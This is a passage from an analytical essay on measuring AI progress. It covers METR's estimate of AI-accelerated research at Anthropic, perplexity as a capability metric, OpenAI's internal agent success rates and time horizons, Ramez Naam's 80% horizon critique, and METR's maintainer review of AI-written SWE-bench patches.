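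METR also has evidence that doesn't depend on the index. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae, METR considered such answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company as much.

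Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which depended on redacted material. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

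The exact number matters because companies attach commitments and public statements to it. In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that using AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. The range of estimates is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

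### Perplexity

Another way to avoid ceilings is to measure how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage it did not see in training and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Evaluators take the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

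Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and lower values of both are better. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. The newsletter thezvi quotes his post and Microsoft's response. The last column below shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

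| Log-perplexity | What it refers to | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.819 | Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 44% |
| about 0.76 | the OpenAI model that Pachocki says began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | the range in which he expects further transformative abilities | 50% to 51% |

If Pachocki is right, a gain of a few percentage points in predicting text can accompany a very large change in what a model can do. But other things improved at the same time, so his account doesn't show that lower perplexity caused the advance in mathematics. The scale also doesn't indicate which abilities will appear at 0.70.

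OpenAI's graph also shows that perplexity leaves out much of the progress in models, because it is measured on the base model, before the later training that teaches a model to reason and use tools. Perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. Yet Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rose by about 1.05 units from GPT-4 to GPT-5 alone, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

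Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. *thezvi* describes this as doubtful but possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of text for the test. It also mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A change of tokenizer can change the log-perplexity even if the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 1,000. If the tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,250 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.80, but if it cuts it into 1,100 longer tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.91. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer tokens, so an uncorrected graph would understate the improvement after GPT-4. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens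 avoids this. Microsoft's result is directly comparable with OpenAI's because both used the same tokenizer and text.

Perplexity has no ceiling like a benchmark's, but log-perplexity can't fall below zero, and in practice it stops well above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. Lewis compares perplexity to human reaction time, which researchers can measure precisely but which correlates weakly with intelligence. A model that predicts text twice as accurately is not necessarily twice as capable, just as a person who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent.

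This may not matter much for Pachocki's purpose. A rule that requires extra safeguards below a log-perplexity of 0.70 needs only a reliable ordering of models and a fair comparison between companies, not equal intervals. The larger problem is that a developer could make a model much more capable through later training without changing its perplexity.

### Money as a measure

Lewis thinks money may be the least bad measure of progress. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to them, in units that have a real zero and no upper limit, though it doesn't show how much more capable the new model is. Most people can see why a doubling of unemployment would matter without the kind of theory they would need to judge whether an ECI of 300 would matter.

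Economic measures have their own distortions. Subsidies can inflate demand, and a product only slightly better than its rivals may win most of the market. Economic effects may also come long after the ability that causes them, because companies have to reorganise their work first. Lewis notes that AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is still hard to detect. Whether growth looks explosive or slight therefore also depends on which economic measure is used.

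## What success rates in real software and research work show

Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can score, so they leave out much of what programmers and researchers do. Other evidence comes from tracking what happens when people use agents for their own work, or from asking software maintainers whether they would accept an agent's changes.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November. The last four columns of the table below are calculated from them.

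| Estimated human time | March | October | Points gained | Success rate multiplied by | Fall in failure rate | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 2.0 | 30% | 2.9 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 2.7 | 25% | 3.6 |

The shorter tasks improved slightly more in points and in failures removed, while the longer tasks improved more in success rate and odds.

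These percentages come from whatever tasks OpenAI's researchers gave to their coding agents, not from a fixed task suite. OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the first report in the series, explains the method. If an AI classifier can find evidence of a task's outcome, it judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI then groups the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a human, not by measured times. The September charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

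Leaving out tasks that the classifier couldn't classify can change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose 46 of every 100 tasks with a clear result were successes, and another 40 tasks couldn't be classified. The true success rate across all 140 could be anywhere from 33%, if all 40 failed, to 61%, if all 40 succeeded.

The two reports also count success differently. In September, a task could count as a success even if a person had stepped in, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The November figures cover only tasks that agents completed on their own, so they don't continue the September series. This difference helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern", able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That description assumes human direction, and the same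 system can fail most four-hour tasks without help.

Success rates varied more between kinds of work than between March and October. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
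| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that success rates between August and October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

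With differences this large, the average can rise even if agents don't improve at anything. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring (79% success) and work on the code that runs finished models (25%). If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, the average would rise from 36% to 52%. OpenAI's September report showed notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work agents do best. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. Comparing tasks of similar length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the mix of work can also change within a length group.

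### A rough time horizon for OpenAI's tasks

The two length groups allow a rough estimate of how fast a 50% time horizon would have grown on this work. The estimate assumes that the shorter tasks take 2.8 hours and the longer ones 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges. The second length is about double the first, so the difference between the groups' log-odds of success gives the slope of the success curve per doubling of task length.

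| | Log-odds at 2.8 hours | Log-odds at 5.7 hours | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | −1.21 | −1.90 | 0.69 |
| October | −0.16 | −0.62 | 0.46 |

The log-odds for the shorter tasks rose by 1.05. Dividing that by March's slope gives 1.5 doublings of the workplace horizon, and dividing it by October's gives 2.3, or one doubling every three to five months. Using the longer tasks, or a separate line for each month, widens the range to between 1.4 and 2.8 doublings. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months implies 1.9 doublings over the same seven months, so on this estimate the workplace horizon grew about as fast as the benchmark horizon.

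Extending the October line to a success rate of 50% gives a horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes, much shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR had already estimated for Claude Mythos Preview in May.

### Naam's 80% horizon

Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology forecaster, reads the same data much more pessimistically. He had already expressed scepticism about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In November, he calculated in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google DeepMind had published a similar chart of success by task length with its Gemini Argon model, but it covers only one period and so shows no trend.

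Naam compares these figures with what benchmarks would predict. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five ECI points. Extending that rule to newer models gives horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's workplace figure, and roughly six hours, 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, overestimated the workplace figures more than 100-fold. Naam acknowledges that the AI Futures Project expected a gap between benchmark and real-world times and has since revised its forecasts.

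A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so a workplace horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach today's benchmark-based estimate in about a year and a half. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is therefore more important than its current size. Naam bases this claim on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

The published length groups fit that claim, though they also suggest rapid growth at 50%. The first two rows below extend the lines through the two groups to shorter tasks.

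| Human time | March | October | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (extended) | 77% | 81% | 4 |
| 1 hour (extended) | 46% | 63% | 17 |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 |

On these lines, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Success improved much more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve and widened the gap between the two horizons. The 80% figure matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because the calculation extends a line through two points to tasks a tenth as long, and Naam adjusted his own figure upwards.

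OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. At five points per doubling, the growth Naam expected comes to 1.9 doublings in seven months. The estimated 50% horizon roughly kept pace, but the 80% horizon grew by only about 0.4 doublings. Naam's phrase "much, much slower than forecast" fairly describes the 80% horizon but not the 50% horizon.

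### How failures on short tasks hold the 80% horizon down

An agent's 80% horizon is the task length at which it fails one task in five, whatever the cause. Some requests at work are too vague to carry out, ask for something impossible, or depend on a broken tool. Lee points out that people in workplaces may not know at the start what needs doing, and may disagree at the end about whether it was done well.

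Suppose the same share of tasks is impossible at every length, and the agent's success on the rest follows a curve with a slope of 0.7, close to March's.

| Impossible tasks | Success needed on the rest to average 80% | 80% horizon, compared with no impossible tasks | 50% horizon, compared with no impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 84% | 75% | 90% |
| 10% | 89% | 50% | 80% |
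| 15% | 94% | 25% | 70% |
| 20% | 100% | no horizon | 60% |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as it would otherwise be, while the 50% horizon is more than two-thirds as long. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon, however capable it was.

A constant share of impossible tasks shortens the horizon without slowing its growth. But if the share rose from 10% to 15% while the length of task the agent can do doubled, the 80% horizon would stay the same and the 50% horizon would grow by about 75%. There is no direct evidence that the share rose, but a rise is plausible. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, and people who trust an agent more may give it vaguer instructions.

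### Checking the gap

Naam allowed for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools, so his 16-minute figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own data would give. He says that uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. That is convincing for the size of the gap, because even if the adjustment were wrong by a factor of two, benchmark-based estimates would still be at least 16 times too long for OpenAI.

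The adjustment matters more for the trend. The ECI rule predicts only about one doubling of the 80% horizon between June and October, and, as the example above shows, a five-point change in the share of impossible tasks could hide all of it. Correcting the trend would require a separate estimate of that share for each month.

The difference between 16 minutes and nine minutes is weak evidence that OpenAI's agents are more dependable, because his figure for Google doesn't appear to include the same adjustment and the two companies' researchers give their agents different work.

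Part of the gap may come from METR's practice of timing people who are new to the project. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast, which is consistent with METR's own comparison of contractors and staff. If OpenAI's time estimates assume such an expert, a task it rates at 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors over two and a half hours. Dividing by ten would reduce Naam's gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about three and four, or roughly half a year of progress at METR's pace.

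OpenAI's September report refers only to the estimated time "a human" would take, so it is unclear whether that correction applies. If "a human" means a typical programmer, most of the gap remains. Timing both staff and outsiders on a sample of OpenAI's tasks would settle the question.

The comparison also extends the ECI rule beyond the models METR has measured, but this is a smaller problem. In Naam's version of METR's chart, Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours, already 15 times as long as his figure for OpenAI. METR's checks suggest that its 80% horizons are, if anything, too short, and longer ones would widen the gap.

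Naam makes little use of data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable workplace results. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed can't substitute for them because it relied mainly on an index of benchmark scores.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly despite the failures. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus help from a mid-career engineer. About two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at their daily peak. A 46% success rate may still save them a lot of time if they check the results. The 80% horizon matters more for work that nobody reviews.

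### Patches that pass the tests but aren't ready to use

A benchmark can also overestimate agents on tasks they appear to have solved. METR first examined this in its August 2025 *Research Update*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model's code passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that a project could use without changes.

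Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. In one, the main function was wrong even though it passed the tests. METR estimated that repairing the four would take an average of 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had needed on average. The 11 that failed the tests would have taken about 48 minutes each, judging from the overall average. So the agent's work might still have saved time, but these were rough estimates by people who could compare the agent's work with the finished human version.

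The 38% success rate is close to what METR's time horizon would predict, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. The main programming work was therefore no harder than in METR's benchmark tasks, and the extra difficulty came from requirements that the tests didn't cover.

In its larger study, published in March 2026, METR asked four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool), three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The study covered 95 tasks and five models: two versions of Claude Sonnet that predate the 2025 Claude 4 series, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

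The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR asked them to apply their usual standards but to ignore missing tests, which the agents had not been told to write. This makes the study more lenient than the earlier one.

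The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections reflected changing standards or differences in taste. METR allowed for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the score from the automatic tests.

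### How firm the estimate of half is

With only 47 human patches, sampling error alone means their true acceptance rate could be between about 55% and 81%. Dividing an unadjusted 34% by that rate gives an adjusted figure between 42% and 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that reviewers reject some good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accepted one in ten bad patches, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the patches were good, instead of 50%. But some reviewers may have recognised the original human patches, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted scores too low.

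METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests. It checked this on 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task (3.7%). OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found serious flaws, mostly tests that are too strict, in 82 of Verified's 500 tasks (16%). The two results are compatible, because with only 27 tasks the 95% confidence interval for METR's figure reaches about 19%. If the higher figure is right, maintainers would accept some of the work that the benchmark rejects, and the overall gap would be smaller.

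The study doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had a single attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments as a human contributor would. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems with style and project standards. To test that, it would have to give agents the maintainers' comments and see how many rejected patches they could make acceptable.

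### Whether the gap slows the trend

If maintainers judged agents more harshly than the tests did by a constant amount, benchmark scores would be too high but would still show the right rate of progress. METR estimates the gap much more precisely than the trend. The table gives both estimates with their standard errors.

| Analysis | Tests' score minus maintainers' (points) | Extra yearly gain in the tests' score (points a year) |
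|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, five models | 24.2 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
| Without the 68% adjustment | 34.9 ± 2.2 | 15.5 ± 4.6 |
| Only models that were the best at release | 20.6 ± 3.0 | 4.1 ± 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 ± 4.6 | −12.1 ± 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 ± 4.1 | 21.4 ± 7.6 |

The gap is between 18 and 35 points in every row. The difference in trend is significant only at the 10% level in the main analysis and has the opposite sign for scikit-learn. METR calls this difference weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance is rising more slowly. Restricting the analysis to the best models removes only GPT-5, whose code quality was well below the Anthropic models', and cuts the estimated difference by more than half.

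If maintainers' acceptance rate rose by fewer percentage points than the pass rate, that wouldn't necessarily mean that passing patches were getting worse. If maintainers always accepted half of the patches that passed, a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 70% would raise the acceptance rate from 20% to 35%. The acceptance rate would gain 15 points and the pass rate 30, but both would have grown by 75%.

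Accept-or-reject decisions also hide some improvement. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would accept barely changed, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only problems with style or project standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reduced those problems. Binary scoring has a similar effect on long tasks, where an agent can fix several faults before its score jumps.

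Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model METR tested here, is far weaker than Claude Opus 5, which passes 97% of SWE-bench Verified. That score isn't enough to infer what share of Opus 5's patches maintainers would accept. If they still rejected half of the patches that passed the tests, its acceptance rate would be below 50%, and maintainers' reviews could measure further progress long after the automatic tests had stopped doing so.
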